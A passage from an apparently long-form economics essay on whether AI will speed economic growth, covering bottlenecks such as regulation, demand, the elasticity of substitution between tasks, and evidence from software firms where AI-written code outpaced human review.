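Halving the discovery time shortens the whole process by a quarter. Halving it again would save only another two and a half years. Cowen's example of 10 years therefore assumes either AI extraordinary enough to make discovery instant or some institutional change that also speeds up trials and approval.

A shorter process gets each drug to patients sooner, but it doesn't by itself produce more drugs a year. Suppose laboratories propose 100 candidates a year, trials have room for 50, and one in ten of those succeeds. Patients then get five new drugs a year. If AI raises the number of candidates to 1,000, trials still have room for only 50, so patients still get five. Cowen makes this argument in his essay about a tenfold rise in good drug ideas, where the constraint is the FDA's rate of approval.

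But AI could also pick better candidates. In the example, 45 of the 50 trial places go to drugs that fail. If the best 50 of the 1,000 candidates succeeded one time in five, patients would get ten new drugs a year without any change to the rules or the number of trials. Better discovery can therefore ease a later bottleneck, though in this example the 50 trial places still limit patients to at most 50 new drugs a year.

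The research that comes before a trial has its own delays. The Gradient describes a scientist who must both summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes. Even if software does all the reading, someone has to do the pipetting by hand, and an ethics board may still have to approve the study.

### Land, power, transport and medicine

*Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* summarises a 2023 essay in which Dourado, an economist, extended this reasoning to four large sectors. In housing, he blames land-use policy. He had once expected the internet to break the estate agents' cartel, but it did not. In energy and transport, he thinks software could make things run better but regulation determines how much anyone can build. In medicine, the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he attributes most of the increase to dysfunction in the industry.

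Dourado expects AI to transform media, but media make up only about 2% of world output. As with software, making media free and unlimited would add little to total output.

His evidence is that American productivity growth stayed weak despite computers, the internet and smartphones, except between 1995 and 2005. He says these technologies never addressed the biggest bottlenecks in the four sectors. The record also fits a simpler explanation, that computers could not lay bricks or examine patients, and that machines able to do so will raise productivity more. The two explanations differ most for housing, where a robot bricklayer lowers the cost of a house but doesn't help on a plot where the law forbids building.

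AI could help people work through the rules by drafting applications and searching case law. However, a neighbour who opposes a building can use the same software as the developer, so cheaper legal work won't necessarily lead to faster decisions.

### If ideas are not what is missing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses". EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* asks whether a shortage of researchers is what holds growth back. (EIG is the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation.) It starts from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which

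growth = number of researchers × efficiency of each researcher

The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. In Romer's model, this means that researchers became less efficient. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that this happened in many industries. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. If falling research efficiency is the whole problem, millions of AI researchers are the right remedy.

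Teresa Fort and four colleagues studied more than forty years of data on American firms. They found that firms now get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and that an idea still helps a firm grow about as much as it used to. Growth has instead slowed across all firms, whatever their ideas. The study doesn't identify the cause, but EIG suggests several possible ones. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, and a slower-growing labour force may lead to fewer new companies. Market leaders also tend to have more political connections and to innovate less. Regulation may contribute too, though EIG cites work finding that federal rules alone can't explain the decline.

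EIG concludes that a large increase in new ideas might not bring a productivity boom, but that doesn't quite follow from Fort's results. If ideas still help firms as much as ever and the slowdown affects all firms equally, extra ideas should still add to growth, only from a lower starting point. EIG's conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that firms grow mainly by taking customers from each other, so their gains cancel out in the national total. EIG's point about diffusion gives the conclusion partial support, because an idea that stays inside one firm adds little to the wider economy.

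### Too few buyers

All these limits restrict what the economy can produce. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that what people can afford to buy could also be a limit. The argument appears in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* explains the mechanism and shows simulations from Rungcharoenkitkul's work.

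The model has two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, and workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do. Suppose the economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. If workers spend 95% of their income on consumption and owners spend 40%, consumption is 73 and investment is 27.

Then firms automate more tasks. Output rises by a fifth to 120, but wages fall to 40 and owners now earn 80. Consumers buy 70, which is 4% less than before, and the other 50 goes to investment.

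A firm deciding whether to automate the next task weighs the cost of the innovation against the profit it expects from future sales. If it expects the consumer market to keep shrinking, the innovation isn't profitable, and the firm leaves the task to people even though a machine could do it. When enough firms decide this way, automation stalls. In the simulation, growth first rises above its historical 2% a year and eventually falls below it.

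The same model can also produce steady 2% growth, a modest permanent boost or explosive growth. According to BIS, the outcome depends on how far AI profits and innovation rely on consumer demand, how fast competition cuts margins and how fast AI equipment becomes obsolete, all of which are uncertain. Reliance on consumers matters most here, because the 50 spent on investment is also a source of demand. If firms can profit by selling machines to other firms that make machines, the feedback that Erdil and Besiroglu describe can continue with a small consumer market. The natural rate of interest (roughly, the rate that keeps the economy in balance) rises at first in both the explosive and the stalling simulations. A rise in interest rates would therefore not show which was under way.

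No data can yet test this, because workers have not been displaced on a large scale. Other models suggest that the effect is real but easier to manage than the simulation implies. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, finds that output would shrink only under unrealistic assumptions. Under milder ones, weak demand could push growth from AI towards the low end of current forecasts, and governments have tools to counteract it. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also find that AI can cause a slump through weak demand, and that lower interest rates can turn it into a boom.

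Firms may automate even when demand is weak. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm automates to gain an advantage over its rivals and ignores the customers they lose when it cuts wages. The gains in market share cancel out, and firms automate more than is good for them as a group. Weak demand can still discourage automation, because a firm may ignore its own small effect on the market while foreseeing that the market as a whole will shrink.

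### Limits that people choose

Technology can remove some of these limits, while others last only as long as people keep them.

| Limit | What would lift it |
|---|---|
| Shortages of electricity, chips and grid equipment | Building more of them |
| Time spent finding trial patients and writing reports | Better software |
| Years of waiting to see whether a drug prevents a disease | Reliable early signs of success, which regulators would have to accept |
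| Land-use rules, licences and approval standards | A political decision |
| A wish for human judges or teachers | A change in what people want |
| A shrinking consumer market | A different distribution of income |

BIS reports growing physical bottlenecks in power, advanced chips and grid equipment, but describes them as temporary. They delay growth, and the high prices they cause pay for the new supply that ends them.

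A high price doesn't remove a rule in the same way. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, patients would lose more from each year of delay, so they would have more reason to demand faster approval. Countries that changed their rules would also pull ahead of those that did not. China's decades of rapid growth after Deng Xiaoping took over show how much an economy can gain when its institutions change, although China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

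Other pressures work against reform. Cowen expects opposition to grow as AI changes more of daily life, and concentrated interest groups often defend rules that harm everyone else a little. His example of clean water supports Kremer's doubt that a high reward always gets a bottleneck fixed. The millions of people who lack clean water did not choose to, and those who could fix the problem suffer little from it.

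Some of these limits may be ones people want. A country that keeps human judges after machines can do the job may record lower output, but if its citizens prefer human judges, they get a benefit that output figures leave out. By contrast, a family that waits two years for permission to build a house may get nothing in return for the delay.

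## How easily one kind of work can replace another

A task may stay slow because machines can't do it, because the law forbids them to, or because people prefer a human. In each case, the damage to output depends on how easily other work can replace the task, which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures. Economists who expect slow growth think σ between tasks is well below one. Some optimists think it is above one, and others accept a low value but expect machines to do every task.

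Forecasts depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free output on tasks that now account for a third of GDP would raise GDP by 14% if σ is 0.25, but by about 240% if it is 0.75.

Long-run growth is just as sensitive. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if Φ, the feedback from output to ideas, is above one. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

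Φ ≈ (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

Here, in percent a year, 0.5 is the assumed improvement of people at their tasks, x is the automation rate, and 3 is the growth of total output. With the paper's x of 1.7, Φ is about 0.88 at a σ of 0.2, 0.98 at 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.5. It passes one when σ is about 0.32, so the paper's baseline of 0.3 is almost on the line between very fast steady growth and an explosion.

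### Estimates from capital and labour

Jones and Tonetti have no direct measurement of σ between tasks, so they rely on the many studies of how easily capital replaces labour.

The broadest study of how easily capital and labor can replace each other is *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), a meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and three colleagues. It pools 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 studies. The published estimates average 0.9. Gechert and colleagues conclude that this is too high, and attribute much of the error to publication bias, since implausible or statistically weak results tend to go unpublished. Correcting for this and for two problems of method lowers the average to 0.3.

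In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) compared American factories in places with different wages to see how much more capital the high-wage plants used. After adding the effect of production moving between plants, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Young, whose finding about shrinking effective capital is discussed above, fitted a production function with capital, labour and purchased inputs to American industry data and got 0.4 to 0.5.

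The last column applies each estimate to the same third of the economy.

| Study | Estimate | Gain in GDP if σ were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 19% |
| Young | 0.4 to 0.5 | 31 to 50% |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 to 158% |

Jones and Tonetti treat all of these as upper limits on σ, because a firm facing higher wages can save labour in two ways. It can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, which is the response σ describes, or it can automate a task that people do.

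Suppose a firm has 50 machine tasks and 50 human tasks of equal size, σ is 0.3, and wages rise by 10%. If the firm keeps the same division of tasks, its ratio of capital to labour rises by 2.9%. If it also moves one human task to a machine, the ratio rises by about 7.1%. An economist who saw only the firm's total capital and labour would calculate an elasticity of 0.72.

If that is right, σ should be somewhat below the meta-analysis estimate of 0.3. The baseline of 0.3 fits the two higher estimates better, and the 0.2 in the version Bayesian Investor discusses is compatible with all three. But the argument for an upper limit assumes that σ is the same for every pair of tasks. AI will take over particular tasks, which may be much easier or harder to replace than the average for all capital and labour.

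### Computers and the slow-growing sectors

Computing is a useful test because its price has fallen so much. When σ is below one, an input's share of income should fall as the input becomes abundant. Jones and Tonetti find in official data that information technology's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They regard the fall as what a σ below one predicts.

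The size of the fall fits a σ of 0.3 less well. If computing had become ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000 (a round number for illustration), then with a σ of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, the share would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.9%. The actual drop to 3.0% implies a σ of about 0.84 under the same assumptions. But firms did find new uses, which pushed the share up, so the true σ should be lower than 0.84. The chart is good evidence that σ is below one, but weak evidence about how far below. During the boom, when the share was rising, the same calculation would have given a σ above one.

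Baumol's theory predicts that sectors that improve slowly will become relatively more expensive and take up a growing share of the economy. William Nordhaus tested this in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008) with data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices in the slow-improving sectors rose relative to other prices, and their real output fell relative to that of other sectors, so buyers switched away to some extent. But they didn't switch enough to stop these sectors' share of the economy from growing in dollar terms, and this shift lowered overall productivity growth.

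That pattern also suggests an elasticity below one, though between products rather than tasks. The inference is uncertain for two reasons. Richer families want more healthcare and schooling at any given price, which raises the share of spending on them whatever σ is. Statisticians also struggle to measure quality in services, so a sector that looks stagnant may have improved.

In *Bottlenecks* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson used data on which industries supply which others, and found that an industry's productivity grew more slowly when its suppliers' progress was more uneven. They estimate that if progress had stayed as even as it was in 1977–87, American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007. Their test is closer to the weak-link mechanism than Nordhaus's, because it concerns inputs that producers have to combine. But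 the result is a statistical association, and it doesn't give a value for σ.

### Accountants and bricklayers

Every estimate of σ comes from past changes, most of them tiny compared with a thousandfold increase in cognitive work. An elasticity that is accurate for small changes can be badly wrong for large ones.

An example economy has two kinds of work, computer work and on-site work, and two kinds of firm. For each unit it produces, an accounting firm needs 3 units of computer work and 1 of on-site work, while a bricklaying firm needs 1 unit of computer work and 3 of on-site work. Neither firm can change these proportions, so σ is zero within each firm. Buyers don't care which of the two services they get, which makes the example as favourable to substitution as possible. The supply of on-site work stays fixed at 4 units throughout.

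| Computer work | Accounting | Bricklaying | Total output | Output predicted from the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,001 |

As computer work grows from 4 to 12, the two kinds of work behave like perfect substitutes, because on-site workers can leave bricklaying for accounting. Each extra unit of computer work adds a quarter of a unit of output. At 12, no bricklayers are left to move. Accounting needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, so more computer work then adds nothing to output. An economist with data from only the first two rows could not detect this limit.

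In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research institute, Matthew Barnett estimated that about 34% of tasks can be done remotely. He fitted a production function to American data from 2008 onwards to estimate how easily remote and on-site work can replace each other. Most of the useful variation came from the pandemic, when about a third of the workforce moved to remote work. The fit gave an elasticity of substitution of about 12. At a rounded value of 10, a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output 300-fold. At his cautious value of 0.5, it would raise output only 1.5 to 3 times, depending on how many displaced workers found other work.

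The high estimate is hard to trust even for small changes, because the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move and government support was propping up output at the time. The low estimate is also shaky, since Barnett took it from research on how households in poorer countries trade off food against other goods.

In a model, the elasticity can also change because of AI's own costs. *AI and Scale* (2026) examines computer vision, where a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and then a small cost for each use. As computing gets cheaper, the elasticity between labour and AI in the model falls from above one to below one. Labour's share of income first shrinks, then recovers, because below one a further fall in AI's price leaves a larger share for workers. Early evidence from firms that adopt AI could therefore show easy substitution and be a poor guide to what comes later.

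### More time and new products

Optimists can raise the same objection, because estimates of σ based on small, recent changes may also be too low. A factory that can't replace a part this month may design it out of the product within ten years.

Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher when producers have more time to adjust. Using fairly short-run movements, Enghin Atalay's *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (2017) found an elasticity close to zero between the materials that industries buy from one another. Oberfield and Raval's higher estimates come from wage differences between places, which last for decades and so gave factories time to adapt. Yet even these long-run estimates are below one. Much of the long-run flexibility comes from giving tasks to machines, which Jones and Tonetti count as automation, separately from σ. The optimists' best long-run case may be computing. Its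 income share is only about a fifth lower than before the dot-com boom despite an enormous fall in price, so its effective elasticity, counting new uses, has been only a little below one.

New products are a different problem for the model, because it has a fixed list of tasks and treats inventions as new ways of doing them. Nobody in 1900 repaired computers or entered data into spreadsheets. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, adding one can easily reduce output, because production then depends on one more task being done well.

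A new product does more for growth when people consume it on its own than when it becomes another step in making existing products. If AI made possible a form of entertainment that needed no scarce human work, and people were happy to spend most of their income on it, output could grow faster than the old bottlenecks would otherwise allow. Jones and Tonetti tried adding new varieties of goods to their model, each with its own tasks. They report that this made the model much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

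Whether new products can relieve a bottleneck depends on how readily buyers switch to them from old ones, which is again an elasticity of substitution. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) use 0.9 for consumers choosing between the products of different industries, 0.5 between a firm's own labour and capital, taken together, and the inputs it buys, and 0.001 between those bought inputs. These values are modelling assumptions informed by earlier estimates. At 0.9, output is still limited, but the limit is so high that it hardly matters. If a third of what consumers buy became free and unlimited, total output would be about 38 times as large.

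Coey argues more generally in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that parameters fitted to the past 40 years or more may not hold with AI. His examples are the parameters for research, but the same doubt applies to σ. The warning is fair, but it gives no reason to expect a higher σ rather than a lower one.

### The automation rate that ChatGPT estimated

The historical part of Jones and Tonetti's argument also depends on the automation rate, which is less well supported than σ. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate the key "weak link" in their results.

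They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool, rather than research assistants, to comb the literature on each industry. The tool first listed about 100 essential tasks for an industry, all of which people could in principle do and which existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated the percentage of each task that machines performed, every ten years from 1957 to 2017. The industry's automated share is the simple average of these percentages across tasks. For private business as a whole, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

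The instructions could bias the results. They tell the tool not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, which is sensible but may lead it to list too many of the tasks that machines took over and so raise the measured rate. The printed instructions for the car industry also tell the tool to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version. That mistake may have done no harm, but it suggests that the procedure needed more checking.

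Jones and Tonetti report how their results change with different inputs. The table gives the minimum amount, in percentage points a year, by which machines improved faster than people.

| Sector | Baseline (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | Half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Computers | 9.5 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
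| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 8.5 | 6.5 | 12.1 | 2.2 |
| Software | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.3 | −1.0 |

Changing σ changes the size of the machines' lead but never eliminates it. Halving the automation rate reduces the minimum lead to almost zero in private business and makes it negative in software. The true lead could still be large, but the data could no longer be used to show it. The baseline improvement, from people and all other sources, would rise from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, nearly all of the 1.2% annual productivity growth since 1950. There would then be little support for the claim that most past growth came from automation.

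Halving the estimated rate of past automation would weaken the evidence that automation drove past growth, and it would also lower the growth forecast. The approximation for Φ would give about 0.57 instead of 0.98, and long-run growth would be only a little over 1% a year. These figures are rough, because a lower automation rate would also change other parts of the fit.

In this accounting, the plausible values of σ also depend on the automation rate. At a σ of 0.5 and the full automation rate, the baseline for private business is −0.9% a year, which would mean that people got worse at their tasks, or that something else dragged productivity down, for seven decades. To avoid a negative baseline, σ must be about 0.26 or less at the full automation rate, but it can be as high as about 0.6 at half that rate. So a mistake in ChatGPT's judgements could make a wrong value of σ look right.

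Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error. Repetition will show how consistent the tool's results are, but it won't reveal a bias that every run shares. To detect that, someone would have to code a sample of tasks by hand from historical records.

### Data that would settle σ

The best evidence would come from a group of tasks that suddenly became much cheaper, with records of what firms then spent on everything else. Suppose two groups of tasks each make up half of a firm's costs, and the price of one group falls. The table shows the other group's new share of costs, assuming that no tasks move between the groups and nobody redesigns the product.

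| σ | Price halves | Price falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 9% |

If a kind of work starts at half of a firm's costs and its price halves, elasticities of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and 0.7 imply cost shares only seven percentage points apart, and ordinary changes in the firm's business could easily hide the difference. If the price falls a hundredfold, the shares are 16 points apart, and a σ above one would be obvious. AI may soon cause price falls of that size in some kinds of work, such as routine programming.

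Economists can't measure σ from the usual data on AI and jobs, which often score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do. According to the abstract of a paper by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), adding up such scores overstates how many workers AI will displace when tasks are complements, because automating one task changes the value of the others. Measuring σ would require firms' records of hours and spending by task, from before and after they adopted AI, along with what they paid for it. The records would have to cover several years to include the redesigns that come after a firm's first response. They would also have to show which tasks moved from people to machines. Otherwise economists would be measuring σ and automation together, as they do with capital and labour.

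## Whether the constraint is already moving inside firms

Software companies already keep some of the records economists would need to watch a bottleneck move. A developer saves work as a commit, a small set of changes with a description. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. The team then packages the code as a release that people can install. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, logs each of these steps, so researchers can see how much of a gain in writing code reaches the finished product.

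### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of when each developer used the tools.

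The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting up their work.

Because some of the increase may have had other causes, He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. About 12% came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave an average effect since adoption of 14 to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

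Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review as before.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since 21% of 3.1 is about 0.65, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People's capacity to read code closely hardly changed, and the company got round that limit by having people review a smaller share of the code.

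Among pull requests that people reviewed, those written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

It isn't clear what the company lost by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. Perhaps many of the old reviews caught little, or the problems take longer to appear. The data didn't cover outages or how easy the code will be to maintain.

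The researchers also had no measure of what the extra code was worth to customers. They regard the company as a near-ideal site for AI, so its gains are better read as an upper bound than as typical. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but the gain in older ones was 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### From lines of code to releases

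In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers beyond writing code to later stages of production. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which write and edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and submit a pull request.

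The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three tools, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +179% |
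| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column adds results from different groups of developers, and its figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Even so, the gain shrinks at almost every step, as we would expect if people's work on the later steps is a bottleneck.

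Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete figures to estimate how readily more incoming work makes up for limited human effort at the next step. Their best fit is an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks across the economy. In the fitted model, the gain passes from one step to the next by this rule:

gain after the step = [0.75 × (gain before the step)^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

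Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the rule five times gives multipliers of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured multiplier for releases was 1.10.

Under the rule, releases would rise by only 9% even if lines of code grew without limit. Autocomplete had therefore already produced almost all the gain possible from faster typing. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that maximum. If the model is right, they did so by also helping with later steps, such as preparing commits and pull requests.

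The fit is rough. It assumes the same σ at every step and rests on five data points, and the measured gain for releases has a wide margin of error. It also assumes that developers put no extra effort into the later steps. If they did, that effort would look like easy substitution in the model, and the true σ would be even lower than the fitted one. But if autocomplete made code wordier, the drop after the first step would look too steep and the fitted σ would be too low.

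### What else could explain the gap

A project that releases a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without releasing more often, so counting releases would miss the gain. Releases also take time to prepare, and the effect of agents on them built up gradually.

Some of the gain at the early steps may not come from AI, because developers tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a rise of about 23%. That is well below the 109% for supervised agents, but larger than the agents' effect on releases.

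The percentages also overstate how much AI increased the total amount of code. They average each developer's percentage gain, so doubling one commit a week counts as much as doubling a hundred. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a paper in *Science*, estimates that AI wrote about 29% of the functions in American Python code but raised the total number of code contributions per quarter by only 3.6%.

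After software is released, customers still have to adopt it. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions also increased sharply, and new apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly from a long decline. Yet in all three stores, the total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months was flat or falling.

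Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did little for consumers, even in serving particular tastes. They point out that the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. But if launches doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings rose by a third. Some of these may suit their users better than what they had before, a benefit that total usage wouldn't show.

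The evidence of a bottleneck is clearest for review, because He and colleagues could see both the reviewers' load and the delay. Neither research team measured testing separately from the other steps between the pull request and the release. App usage may have stayed flat because the apps were poor and had not been tested or polished enough, or because people have limited time for apps. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these two explanations with their data.

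### The cost of checking

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that much of the time AI saves will go into checking its work. He calls this the "verification tax". Computers did arithmetic reliably, but AI can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Someone has to catch these errors, and that takes the knowledge AI was supposed to replace.

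Suppose a report takes six hours to write and two to check. AI cuts the writing to one hour, but checking an unfamiliar draft takes four. The report now takes five hours instead of eight. If the checking took eight hours, the report would take nine, and AI would have slowed the work down.

Frey cites evidence that AI can either speed up work or slow it down. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, with the largest gains among novices, whose answers were fairly easy to judge. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects were about 19% slower with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, which predate the models that coincided with the steepest growth at the company He and colleagues studied.

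Their results support Frey's claim that work shifts to checking, but not the claimed amount. If checking had used up all the time saved, output per developer would not have risen by nearly half. But the company also checked less, which accounts for part of its gain.

Many pull requests in open-source projects also close without a recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the comments that were left. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests people made with AI closed faster than those people made alone, and that most of them closed without an explicit review.

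Thorough checking does seem to take more work for AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found that the rounds were longer but not more numerous.

Code is easier to check than a legal argument, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works and an automated reviewer can catch many mistakes. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, had to answer for a court filing with citations that AI had invented. The opposing lawyers, not the firm's own reviewers, had found the errors. Frey's argument is therefore likely to apply more strongly to law or medicine than to programming, although there is less data on those fields.

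He also warns that firms that hire fewer juniors will eventually run short of people who can check work. The evidence on who benefits from AI is mixed. In the *Science* paper, experienced developers gained from AI while early-career developers showed no significant benefit, which suggests that using AI well takes expertise. But He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority.

### What people do with the time they save

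If AI takes over some of a person's tasks, that person has more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb model this in their 2026 paper, *O-Ring Automation*. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken over, and, as in Kremer's theory, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together.

Suppose someone spends eight hours on a job with four equally important tasks. The quality of each task is t/(t+1), where t is the hours spent on it, so two hours give a quality of 0.67. The table shows the value of the job, as a percentage of the value of a perfect job, when the machine's quality is also 0.67 and when it is 0.9.

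| Tasks done by machine | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value with machine quality 0.67 | Value with machine quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 26% | 35% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 28% | 52% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 | 26% | 65% |

When a machine takes over one of a worker's four tasks, the value of the job rises from 20% to 26%, even if the machine is no better than the worker, because the worker does the other three tasks more carefully. Once the machine has taken over two tasks, giving it a third lowers the value, because the worker now has time to do that task better than the machine can. So whether a task is worth automating depends on which others have already been automated.

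Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Whether pay rises also depends on how the firm and the worker share the gain. American travel agents are a partial example. A newsletter post by pushandutt in *How to AI?* reports that employment at travel agencies is 60% below its dot-com-era peak, but that the remaining agents earn 99% of the average private-sector wage, up from 87% in 2000. They moved to planning expensive trips after booking was automated. Their average pay may also have risen because the lowest-paid agents left.

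The benefit disappears if the remaining task becomes harder. In an example from the same post, AI raises the quality of one task from 0.5 to 0.9, but the quality of the other falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because only the difficult cases are left. The value of the job falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

Developers at the company that doubled its pull requests showed little sign of using the time they saved to review more carefully. The median reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The company had set a target for merged pull requests but none for review quality. The benefit in Gans and Goldfarb's model depends on people moving their time to the bottleneck, so a firm that rewards other work may not get it.

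### When nobody has to check

The economist Luis Garicano expects gains from AI to stay small while people must supervise it, and to jump once they no longer have to. In an interview with Epoch AI, he said that a lawyer with an AI assistant does somewhat better work but is still limited by the hours in a day, whereas an AI that can do the lawyer's job alone removes that limit.

A person who needs an hour to check each piece of work can approve eight a day. Cutting the check to half an hour raises this to 16, and cutting it to six minutes raises it to 80. Most of the gain comes from removing the last few minutes, because once the work needs no check, the number depends only on how much computing the firm buys.

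*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in jobs where AI can carry out several steps in a row without a person in between. If a person checks only the end of each chain, four consecutive AI steps need one check, while four that alternate with human steps need four. A small improvement in AI can therefore bring a large gain if it joins two chains. The paper's evidence suggests that AI does tend to take over neighbouring steps, and that it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered.

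The jump applies only to the part of the chain that no longer needs people. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, the company began letting AI review and approve some pull requests without a person, which shortened the wait for those requests. Someone still had to decide which features to build, and customers still had to want them. Garicano likewise expects a new medicine to wait for regulators and doctors.

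Firms can also remove people too early. According to pushandutt's post, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI agent had replaced about 700 customer-service workers. Fifteen months later it was hiring people again because service had worsened.

### Productivity and prices in the whole economy
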